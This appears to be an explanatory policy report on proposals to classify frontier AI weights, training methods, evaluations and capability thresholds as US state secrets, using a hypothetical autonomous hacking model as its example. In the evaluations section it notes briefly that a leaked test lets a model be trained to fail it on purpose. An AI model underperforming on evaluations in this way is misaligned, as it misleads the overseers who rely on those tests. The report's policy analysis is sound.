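# Proposals to Classify Frontier AI Models and Research as State Secrets

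## How US state secrecy works and what frontier AI consists of

Proposals to classify frontier AI would place frontier models, or the research behind them, under the kind of government secrecy that now covers intelligence sources, war plans and nuclear weapon designs. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States, private companies build these models, largely with private money, which raises the legal question of whether the government could classify them.

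Suppose an American company with no government contract trains a general-purpose model, and its own tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company wants to sell access to it. Some officials want only a small vetted group to be able to use it or learn how to build another. They could not simply classify the model under the ordinary rules, which cover only information that the government owns, controls or had produced for it. But "the model" consists of several different things, and officials can use more than one kind of secrecy.

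### The parts of a model

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Leading American developers do not publish the size of theirs, so the example here is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight, because Moonshot had compressed them. The download fits on one portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. To run the model, however, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026).

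Weights are the easiest part of a model to secure, because a company that keeps them closed can hold them on a limited number of guarded servers. But *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack them. A rival can also obtain much of their value without access to the weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Selling access to the hacking model therefore exposes some of its abilities to copying, however well the company guards its servers.

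The training recipe is the set of algorithms, data choices and engineering know-how that produced the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, examines how such know-how escapes. A person can pass on some techniques in a few sentences, while a complete custom training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code. The know-how is found in code repositories, on laptops, in chat messages and slide decks, and in the heads of researchers and executives. The 20 experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences, former employees, and recruits placed by foreign services. Six of the report's 44 attack routes are specific to know-how, among them reading a screen over someone's shoulder. These are the judgements of a small group of specialists, not a count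 of actual thefts, but some of the most valuable ideas in AI are clearly short enough to explain in conversation, unlike a terabyte of weights.

The weights and the recipe also differ in what they give a thief. A thief with the weights of the hacking model and the chips to run it can start hacking at once, but has only that one model, which later models will overtake. The recipe is of no immediate use without chips, data and skilled engineers, but a thief who has these can use it to build a series of successor models. A secrecy rule that covered only the weights would leave the recipe unprotected, and a rule that covered the recipe would have to regulate what people say in conversation.

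Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. For the hacking model, an evaluation might consist of a simulated company network and a log of how far the model got into it. The test material may be large, but the results can fit on a page. Developers hold their own tests, and outside testers and government agencies hold others. If a test leaks, a developer can train a model to pass it, or to fail it on purpose, and the test no longer measures what the model can do. A capability threshold, the test result above which special rules apply, can be a single number. It can leak without being disclosed, because a company that learns whether its model scored above or below the threshold can infer something about where the threshold is.

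The US government has already put the testing of AI models' hacking abilities under secrecy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, executive order 14409 of June 2, 2026, told agencies to build a classified process for measuring these abilities. It also gave the director of the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence service, the authority to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The order does not make the models themselves secret and explicitly does not require a licence to release them, so a model could go through a classified test and still go on sale.

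### How information becomes classified

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked secret, open only to cleared people who need it. The governing rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. It has three levels, and the difference between them is the harm that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure:

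- Confidential: damage to national security
- Secret: serious damage
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The official should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to, and should choose the lower level if the doubt is about which level applies. Nobody has a right to enforce the first of these instructions in court.

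Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials designated by the president, and officials with written delegated authority can make an original decision to classify information. An engineer at the company that built the hacking model could not classify it, even if the test results were alarming. The information must also fall into one of eight subject categories. The hacking model would fit fairly easily into two of them: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.

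It is less clear whether the training recipe can be classified. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", and it forbids using classification to restrain competition. A better method for cleaning training text improves both a model's hacking ability and its French, so it may or may not count as clearly related to national security. However, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. A recipe made up largely of published techniques might qualify.

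Most classification is derivative, meaning that it applies an earlier decision to a new document. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified material must carry its markings forward, and needs no special authority to do so. Agencies also write classification guides, which list the facts in a programme that are secret and at what level, and staff apply them to each new document. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal year 2017, the last year for which government-wide counts are available. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, though the figures are rough (the government stopped reporting them because the agencies' data were so poor). For AI, the ratio matters more than the totals, because a single line in a guide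 declaring some training method secret would cover every design note, code comment and email that restated it.

Each classified document must show its classification level, who classified it and why, when the secrecy ends, and which portions are secret. Marking portions makes sense for a memo, but it is less clear what it would mean for a model file of 2.8 trillion numbers, none of which is sensitive alone.

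To see classified information, a person must have been found eligible (the clearance), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know that particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. Only a few senior officials can create a special access program, which restricts specific information to even fewer people, and they can do so only when the threat to that information is exceptional and the normal rules are not enough.

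Computers that handle classified information also need approval. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, reminded agencies that staff may not enter classified information into AI systems connected to environments that aren't accredited for it. The notice covers information typed into a model, but if the model itself were classified, the same safeguarding rules would keep its weights off ordinary commercial clouds, and the company could not offer the hacking model to the public over the internet.

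Classification is meant to be temporary, though a leak does not end it. The classifying official must set a date or event for declassification. If the official cannot determine an earlier one, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, for example for information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Some exemptions last 50 years or longer.

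People can ask for an earlier review and eventually appeal to an interagency panel, but the panel is slow. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) puts the panel's backlog at over 1,200 appeals, more than half of which reached the panel because an agency missed its own deadline.

These are long periods for AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, it would halve 15 times in ten years, and matching the hacking model would take roughly one 33,000th of the original computing. The pace may well not hold, but even at a much slower one the default date would seem very late. Officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard, but that happens only if someone reviews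 it.

### Where the duty to keep a secret comes from

Almost all of this system rests on presidential orders rather than acts of Congress. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about the security of military installations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, nothing in that statute's legislative history suggested that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. A president can rewrite the rules without a vote in Congress, but an executive order directs the executive branch and does not by itself oblige a private company to keep its own work secret.

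A secrecy statute can bind people who have never dealt with the government. The main one is the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapons information can be "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone creates it. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. If it did, the hacking model could be a state secret as soon as its maker finished training it, subject to any limits the courts placed on the law.

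Contracts govern many of the cases between these two. Everyone with a clearance has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and companies that take on classified work agree to protect the information involved. Under the Obama administration's order, a contractor, licensee or grantee that produces information it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The maker of the hacking model has no such duty because it has signed no agreement. That could change if it built a version for an intelligence agency or accepted secret test results as part of an early-access deal. The dispute would then be over how much of the model the agreement covered.

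### Trade secrets, export controls and security standards

"Locking down" AI, though often discussed as a single policy, covers several different measures. Many of them do not involve classification, and a company may already be taking some of them.

A company chooses whether to keep its work a trade secret, and it may publish whenever it likes. The law gives owners remedies against theft of valuable information that they take reasonable steps to keep confidential, but it does not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently. Even developers known for openness keep trade secrets. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and a technical report on how it trained the model, but according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, it did not disclose the number or type of chips it used for the main training run, or how much text the model learned from. Classification would give the government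 the choice over disclosure, and the company could not decide to release its own work.

Export controls restrict which countries and foreign nationals may receive a product or technology, and mostly leave domestic use alone. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many foreign destinations. In May, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Under such a rule, the company could still have sold the hacking model to any American customer. If the model were classified, an American bank that wanted to test its own defences with it would need cleared staff and an official reason for access.

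Security standards govern how well a company guards what it has but leave it free to decide what to sell. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to get developers to meet such standards. The strictest is a law with inspections, government attempts to break in, and penalties up to suspension of operations. The others are conditions on selling to the federal government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. They expect the legal mandate to provide the most security and cost the industry the most. That seems right, given how much the weaker options depend on companies volunteering.

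The strictest standards for securing AI can closely resemble classification. RAND's scale for protecting AI has five levels, from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which could involve a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. For training know-how, the top level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme involves isolated facilities, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions, on-site living quarters, and staff who have been cleared or vetted to an equivalent standard. A company could in theory adopt all of this without the government classifying anything, although according to the report some of it may be unachievable without government help. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier companies were between levels two and three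 for their weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether protecting the know-how was worth the disruption, but did not much dispute that the highest levels would be expensive and more effective.

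## What has been proposed since 2023 and which AI information it would make secret

Most of the well-known proposals to tighten control over frontier AI call for stronger security of this kind, licensing, or public ownership. One, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), explicitly asks the government to classify models built by private companies. A month later, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) described a classification scheme for AI research without fully endorsing it.

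### The calls in order

One of the earliest detailed plans was *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which the consultancy Gladstone AI prepared for the US State Department in February 2024. It carries a notice that its views are not the department's. According to Claims Journal (2024), the plan would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, then create a new American regulatory agency, and finally extend the rules to other countries. It would regulate AI companies and does not depend on classifying what they make.

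Four months later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies should guard their work at least as closely as nuclear secrets. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, calls for protecting both model weights and "algorithmic secrets", roughly the training recipe. He thought protecting the recipe was more urgent. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would not help China much, he wrote, but the companies were already developing the methods for far more capable systems, and some of their staff discussed them at parties. He estimated that stealing these methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

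Aschenbrenner's measures include security clearances, constant monitoring of staff, data centres cut off from outside networks, and research done only in rooms built for classified material. He thought companies would need the government's help, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison, but he did not say which law it would use. Trade secret law already allows prison sentences in some cases, while classification could extend the threat to information that the company was willing to publish. He answered the objection that these measures would slow research by arguing that America would do better at 90% of its current speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen, though this comparison is fair only if the security works.

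The story that the Biden administration was ready to classify AI comes from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capital partners who met officials late in Biden's term. Andreessen told it after the 2024 election in an interview with The Free Press, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, he recalled asking officials how they could control AI. They answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for maths or AI if it needed to. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), Horowitz said he had told a White House official that restricting AI models would amount to outlawing maths, because AI is essentially maths. He said the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s.

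The two accounts agree on the main point, but they come from business partners, and Andreessen had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump. Neither describes a plan to classify maths, only an official saying that the government could, and in Andreessen's version the threat is conditional. The Biden administration's published position was much milder. In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended keeping the option to restrict those of some future models. An official probably said something like what the two accounts describe, but it is much less likely that classification was settled policy.

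In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for the government to take part in a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). AGI here means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks. In April 2025 Gladstone AI published a design for a similar program, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It draws on more than 100 interviews and describes a partnership between the government and the leading companies, with new data centres far from cities and intensive vetting of staff. The project could sell models if it could do so securely, and would return the profits to investors. The same month, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compared the task with Los Alamos and argued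 that keeping weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security.

Harris and Harris based much of their case on a judgement that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. Most of the evidence for this comes from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't easily check it. They also asked the government to declassify information about threats more quickly, so that companies would know who was attacking them.

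Neither Harris and Harris nor the commission asked the government to classify models that companies built on their own. The maker of the hacking model is a private company and so isn't subject to the ordinary classification rules, but it could become subject to them as a partner in a joint project.

Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, wanted to go further without a full Manhattan Project. He proposed three tiers:

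- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from minimal public disclosure.
- Makers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and carry out safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models would come under a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal clearances, and the government would audit the data centres.

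Arnold's main reason for classifying models is espionage. He argued that commercial companies can't defend themselves against a determined state, and that requiring them to disclose more about their safety work does not prevent spying. He did not name a law that would let the government classify private models. The bill he supported, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook, which is a much smaller step. He left it to a task force of company executives, independent computer scientists and security officials to decide which models belong in which tier.

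Mark and Scher looked for a legal basis and used the Atomic Energy Act as their model. Under their scheme, Congress would authorise agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government. Researchers would release their findings once the government had declassified them, which comes close to making the research born secret. They also proposed licensing, under which a company would need approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They wanted to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors and rival states, and to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its makers intend. They called both policies sound but said they did not specifically endorse giving them priority, so their paper is better read as a legal feasibility study than as a campaign for classification.

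Scher also worked on a much stricter proposal at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Member states would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, which nobody could publish or teach. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the born secret rule and invention secrecy orders. However, classification normally lets cleared people continue the work in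 secret, whereas this treaty would stop the prohibited work. China would also help enforce the ban, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner and Arnold wanted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

CIA Director John Ratcliffe made the nuclear comparison at an Amazon conference in Washington on June 30, 2026. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* quotes him as saying it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The CIA published the speech as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. Ratcliffe was arguing that the agency should adopt new technology faster. Such a comparison is not a call for nuclear-style secrecy, though people often hear it as one, and critics dispute how far it holds.

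The journalist Spencer Ackerman also called AI a weapon of mass destruction but drew a different conclusion. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) urged the government to nationalise the AI companies on the public's behalf, without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Constitution, however, requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman objects to a handful of rich owners controlling the technology and does not propose secrecy. But once the government owned the weights, officials could classify them under the existing order, and the public might then know less about the models than it does now.

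### What officials would have to define

To make information secret in advance, officials have to describe it well enough for someone to recognise it when it appears. That is much easier for some parts of a model than for others.

The company that trained the hacking model knows which files contain its weights. But nobody can tell what a model can do by reading the numbers in those files, so a rule about weights also needs a test of which models count. It must also cover copies, because developers often compress weights or adjust them with further training, and both change the numbers. Officials could reasonably treat a compressed copy of the hacking model as the same secret. A smaller model distilled from it might have much of its ability but none of the same numbers, and the existing rules for copying and summarising documents do not clearly settle whether that model is the same secret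 too. The description of a particular file stays accurate, but the reason for protecting the file goes out of date as other models catch up.

For the training recipe, officials could start from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition of know-how as novel techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve an AI system. This covers methods used before and during the main training, methods that add abilities to an existing model, and methods that make a finished model cheaper to run or better in use. The words "novel" and "materially" are hard to apply. A researcher often learns whether an idea makes a material difference only by trying it, and sometimes only years later. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2,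 about two years of ordinary progress. But the researchers had tested it mainly on translation, so an official reading the paper in 2017 would have had to recognize a national security secret from those results.

The researcher who makes such a discovery is the first person able to recognise it, and a rule that waited for an official decision would come too late if the researcher had already told a friend. This is why proposals to protect methods tend towards the born secret model, and why Scher and colleagues want a secure channel for people to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. How many people such a rule would bind depends heavily on how broadly officials draw it. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a given company needed the key details of a given breakthrough. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and attendance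 at the main AI conferences at about 70,000.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon they become obsolete or someone else finds them. Some are hard to hide once a product is on sale. For example, outsiders easily noticed and could copy the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Foreign companies publish methods too. Harris and Harris point to three fairly simple techniques that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in its V3 model and then made public, and credit them with improving its computing efficiency more than tenfold. If an American classification guide had already listed one of them, American researchers would still have had to treat it as secret after DeepSeek published it, even though Chinese students could read about it.

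Evaluations are easier to define because someone designs them, and each test has an owner and dated results. But attackers and defenders want the same results. A log of the flaws that the hacking model used to get through a network would help a criminal, but the people who maintain the affected software need it to fix those flaws. Keeping the results secret would also do little once customers had the model, because they could find out what it can do by using it. Officials would also need to update the definition to describe a new test once every new model passed the old one, because the old test would no longer be useful for comparison.

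Of the information that might be made secret, a capability threshold is the simplest to define, because officials choose it themselves. It is also what companies most need to know. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. She points out that the government published the encryption key length that triggered export controls but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that matter and keep the detailed tests secret. The June 2026 order makes less public. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and that the official who decides which models are covered also sets the classified standard.

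### Training compute and measured capability as thresholds

Many proposed rules set thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. De Mooy lists a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in earlier federal policy, a 2026 bill in Congress and the Californian bill SB 1047, and a threshold of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and have officials approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

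Suppose the company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the hacking model. That exceeds all of these thresholds, and the company would have known this before training began. It could therefore have obtained security clearances for its staff and secured its data centre before there was a model to steal. Frontier training also needs thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide.

The trouble comes with the models that follow. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, roughly the same trend as the eight-month halving that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. If it applied to hacking, the computing needed to match the model after *t* years would be:

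2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

That falls below 10²⁶ in under eight months, below the European threshold after about two years and nine months, and below 10²⁴ after nearly five years. The trend is an average for language models, and progress in hacking could be faster or slower. Still, within a year a fixed threshold would fail to cover an equally dangerous model, unless its developer used more computing than necessary.

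The same threshold would also cover more and more models that nobody needs to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. A developer that trains at 10²⁵ today and keeps that pace would pass 10²⁶ in less than a year and a half, even if it built only weather or translation models. Officials could lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, but it would then cover even more harmless models. De Mooy's description of compute as a screen seems right. Officials can use it to choose which models to examine, but it is a poor way to decide which ones are secret.

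A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. For example, a rule might cover any model that breaks into a standard simulated network, without human help, in at least 5 of 20 attempts. It would cover the hacking model, which succeeds in 14, and a later model that has the same skill but used a tenth of the computing. It would not cover the weather model. This type of threshold is clearly the better one for deciding what to keep secret.

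It is a noisier measurement, though. If each attempt is independent, a model with a true success rate of 20% would reach 5 successes about 37% of the time by luck, and a model with a true rate of 30% would fall short about 24% of the time. More attempts would reduce the error but cost more. The result also depends on how long the testers let the model work and on its scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. Better scaffolding can turn a fail into a pass without any change to the model's weights. Hacking is one of the easier things to measure, since testers can check whether the model got into the network. Arnold's suggested criteria include strategic planning and whether a model keeps its goals when someone tries to change them, and it is much less clear what would count as a pass on those.

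A capability test also comes late, because nobody can run it until the model exists. The company could spend months training the hacking model under ordinary commercial security and learn only at the end that it had made a state secret. By then, the methods used to make it would be in the notes, messages and memories of everyone who had worked on it.

Testing a model once is also not enough, because companies keep training models after their first release. Suppose the company's second model, trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, succeeds in 1 attempt out of 20. It is below both the compute line of 10²⁶ and the capability line, so officials clear it and the company puts it on sale. The company then has it attempt thousands of practice break-ins and trains it to repeat whatever worked. This adds 1% to the original computing, for a total of 9.09 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still below the compute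 line. The model now succeeds in 12 attempts out of 20, well over the capability line, but officials would know that only if someone repeated the test.

These figures are invented, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training applied after the main run can greatly improve a model's abilities at low cost. De Mooy proposes pairing the threshold with a way to detect important changes after review. That could work for a model on the company's own servers, where the company can report each new version and officials can test it again.

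It would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who had downloaded the model could do the extra training. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't recall published weights, so they would ban further training above 10²³ operations for models that predate the treaty. The extra run in the example used 9 × 10²³, nine times the limit. A more efficient run of 5 × 10²² would be allowed, and would take around five weeks on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the government then classified the improved version, it would mainly protect the practice exercises and the extra training, since everyone who had downloaded the original would already have the rest.

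### A sample classification guide

A classification guide turns choices like these into instructions that staff can apply. The four lines below are invented examples of entries that a guide for frontier AI might contain.

| Information | Level | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and all copies | Top Secret | After ten years |
| The test score above which a model counts as dangerous | Secret | When officials replace the test |
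| Results of any test in which a model breaks into a network without human help | Secret | When owners have repaired the flaws it used |
| Any method that at least halves the computing needed to train a model to a given ability | Secret | After ten years |

The entry on weights would cover the hacking model, but it would also take the largest translation model off the market. Within a year it might not cover a more efficient model with the same hacking ability, and it would not cover the second model in the example even after the extra training. Officials could do better by testing models and then naming the ones whose weights are secret. A company would know exactly which files to protect and could keep selling its other products. However, a new model would have no protection under the guide until someone had tested it and added its name.

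Keeping the score secret would stop a company from training a model to score just below it, but it would also prevent an honest company from planning. Before spending heavily to train its model, the maker of the hacking model could not tell investors or customers whether it would be allowed to sell it. De Mooy's compromise would help, because a company that knew autonomous hacking would trigger a review could expect one without knowing the exact score.

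The entry on results is too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. A university class that let a small model attack a practice network full of well-known flaws would produce classified information. So would a bank that tested its own defences, and it might then be unable to send the results to the supplier whose software had failed. Yet the entry would not cover a test in which a person had typed one trivial command, because the model would have had human help. It would also leave out failed attempts, although a list of networks that the model could not enter might help someone decide which ones to attack by other means.

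The entry on methods has the most serious problems. It would cover a better way of cleaning text even if the researcher who found it was interested only in French, and it would apply to academics who had never dealt with the government. But if a company found seven improvements that each cut the computing by 10%, none of them would be secret, although together they would cut it by more than half (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). Officials could classify the combination, but someone would have to keep a running total of every small improvement in the company. The entry would also miss the practice break-ins that made the second model dangerous, because they added an ability without saving any computing. Officials could rewrite the entry to cover any method that makes a model better at hacking, but better general training does that too, so the new wording would cover much of ordinary AI research. They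 could instead list particular methods by name, which would be precise but would include only methods they had already heard about.

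## Executive Order 13526 and the contracts that make AI work classified

Officials could not yet apply a guide like this to the hacking model, because the classification rules do not cover work that a company does for itself. Under the Obama administration's order (published on the White House page *21st Century Government*), an authorised official may classify information only if it falls into one of eight subject categories and its disclosure could reasonably cause damage that the official can describe. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The hacking model would probably meet the subject and damage conditions, but it fails the requirement of government ownership, production or control.

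The order repeats the ownership condition in its definition of "information", so the condition limits every rule that uses the word. One of these rules requires contractors to protect information they believe needs classifying. A company that writes radar software for the Air Force and trains a hacking model with its own money therefore appears to have no such duty for the model.

Control is the hardest part of the condition to apply, because the order does not define it. It could mean possession, as when an agency has a copy on its own computers, or the right to decide who else may see the information. The second meaning fits the purpose of the order better, because an agency can't keep a program secret by guarding its own copy if anyone can buy another.

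The subject categories are much less of an obstacle. They cover:

- military plans, weapons systems and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials
- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure
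- weapons of mass destruction

A model that could help design a pathogen would fit the last of these, and one that found weaknesses in ciphers would fit cryptology. The order bars classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. This mostly affects government-funded research, since the ownership condition already excludes privately funded work. A university study of why larger models learn faster should stay open even if a defence agency funded it.

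The order has remained in force through three changes of president. ISOO relied on it in its notice of March 30, 2026, and no amendment or replacement had appeared by early December.

### The hacking model in five situations

How much of the hacking model officials could classify depends on what the company has agreed to do with the government.

| Situation | Company's original weights | Government's copy | Outputs and test results |
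|---|---|---|---|
| No government tie | Not secret | None | Not secret |
| Copy lent for testing | Not secret | Probably not secret | The government's test results can be secret |
| Commercial licence | Not secret | Not secret | Secret if they contain classified material or an official classifies them |
| Copy tuned on classified data | Not secret | Secret | Secret if they reveal that data |
| Model built under a classified contract | Not secret if the company made them earlier for itself | Can be secret | Can be secret |

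If the model had no tie to the government, an official could not classify it, even if certain that it was dangerous. The official's agency might still advise the company. Under a NASA rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information*, if NASA declines to support a company's proposal but thinks it would deserve classification under government jurisdiction, NASA should normally tell the company why the information needs safeguarding. The rule provides only for advice. Officials can classify what they write themselves, so an intelligence assessment of which American networks the model could enter might be Top Secret even while the model was on sale. The main exception to the need for a government tie is privately generated nuclear information, which the Atomic Energy Act covers.

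When a company lends the government a copy of its model for testing, as the June 2026 order allows, the testing agency can classify the results because it produced them. Cleared staff at the company who receive classified results can't share them with uncleared colleagues, who may be best able to fix any problems found. The company still owns the results of its own tests.

Whether the borrowed weights could be classified is less clear. An official might argue that holding a copy puts them under government control, but the company still has the weights on its own servers and may sell or publish them. If possession were enough, the government could classify any commercial software installed in a federal building. Officials would still have good reason to guard the copy while it shared a computer with secret test material, and they might refuse to give the drive back, but they would be doing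 so to protect the test material.

Under a commercial licence, the government may use the model but does not own it, and the secrets are mostly in the prompts and outputs. If an intelligence agency gives the model a secret map of a foreign ministry's network and asks for a way in, the answer draws on the map, so an analyst must carry over the map's markings to it. If the agency instead gives the model public software and the model finds an unknown flaw, the input is unclassified. An official could still classify the result because the agency produced it, or an existing classification guide might already cover it. A bank that found the same flaw with its own licence could publish it.

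The order requires an identifiable person to be responsible for each of these markings, a rule that was easier to follow when people wrote all the documents. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants audits to account for an "explosion" of derivative decisions generated by new technologies on classified networks.

Tuning a copy of a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of material, can make the copy classified. Suppose the agency tunes its copy on 10,000 classified reports about foreign networks. Derivative classification covers generating classified information in a new form, and the tuned copy may be able to reproduce parts of the reports. Nobody can tell from the model's numbers which parts, so the agency would have to treat the whole copy as secret. It would also have to list its sources and adopt the longest secrecy period among them. If 9,999 of the reports were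 due for release after ten years and one after 25, the tuned copy would stay secret for 25 years.

Deciding who may use the tuned copy is also difficult. Under the order, "access" includes the opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, and an analyst entitled to see 500 of the reports could ask the model about the other 9,500. The agency could tune separate copies for separate groups, or limit the model to people who may see every report. ISOO's notice distinguishes fixed models from those that keep changing in response to users. A model that learned from what analysts typed would become a tuned copy even if no one had decided to make one.

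None of this affects the original model on the company's servers. Some tuning methods leave the copied model unchanged and store their adjustments in a small separate file. The agency might then classify only that file, which would fit the order's preference for a classified addendum when only a small part of a document is secret.

When an agency pays for the model itself, the company produces it for the government. Officials can then classify any weights, training data, methods and test results that meet the other conditions, even if the company keeps legal ownership. But the contract does not automatically cover what the company already had. If the company trains its commercial model further on secret exercises supplied by the agency, the original model stays unclassified, but the finished weights can be classified.

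Disputes are likely to be over what engineers discover during the work. If they find a training method that helps as much with French translation as with the secret exercises, the company will want to use it in its products, and the agency can reasonably argue that it paid for the method. A well-drafted contract would settle this before the work began, though rules for methods that nobody has found yet are hard to write.

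### What a president could change by a new order

A president could remove the ownership condition by executive order. Presidents issued new classification rules in *Executive Order 12065* (1978), *Executive Order 12356* (1982) and *Executive Order 12958* (1995). George W. Bush amended the 1995 order in 2003 but kept the ownership condition, and Obama replaced the order with *Executive Order 13526* in 2009.

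Suppose a new order let officials classify the weights of any model that can break into well-defended networks, whoever owns it. Agencies would have to mark and guard any copies they held and add the weights to their classification guides. But the model's developer could continue to sell it, because the order would direct only the executive branch. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, an executive order cannot conflict with an act of Congress, and violating an order leads to administrative sanctions such as reprimands or loss of a job. Criminal penalties have to come from a statute.

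The sanctions in the current order apply to government staff, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They include suspension without pay and loss of access to classified information. They don't cover a company with no such tie to the government, which has no federal job or clearance to lose.

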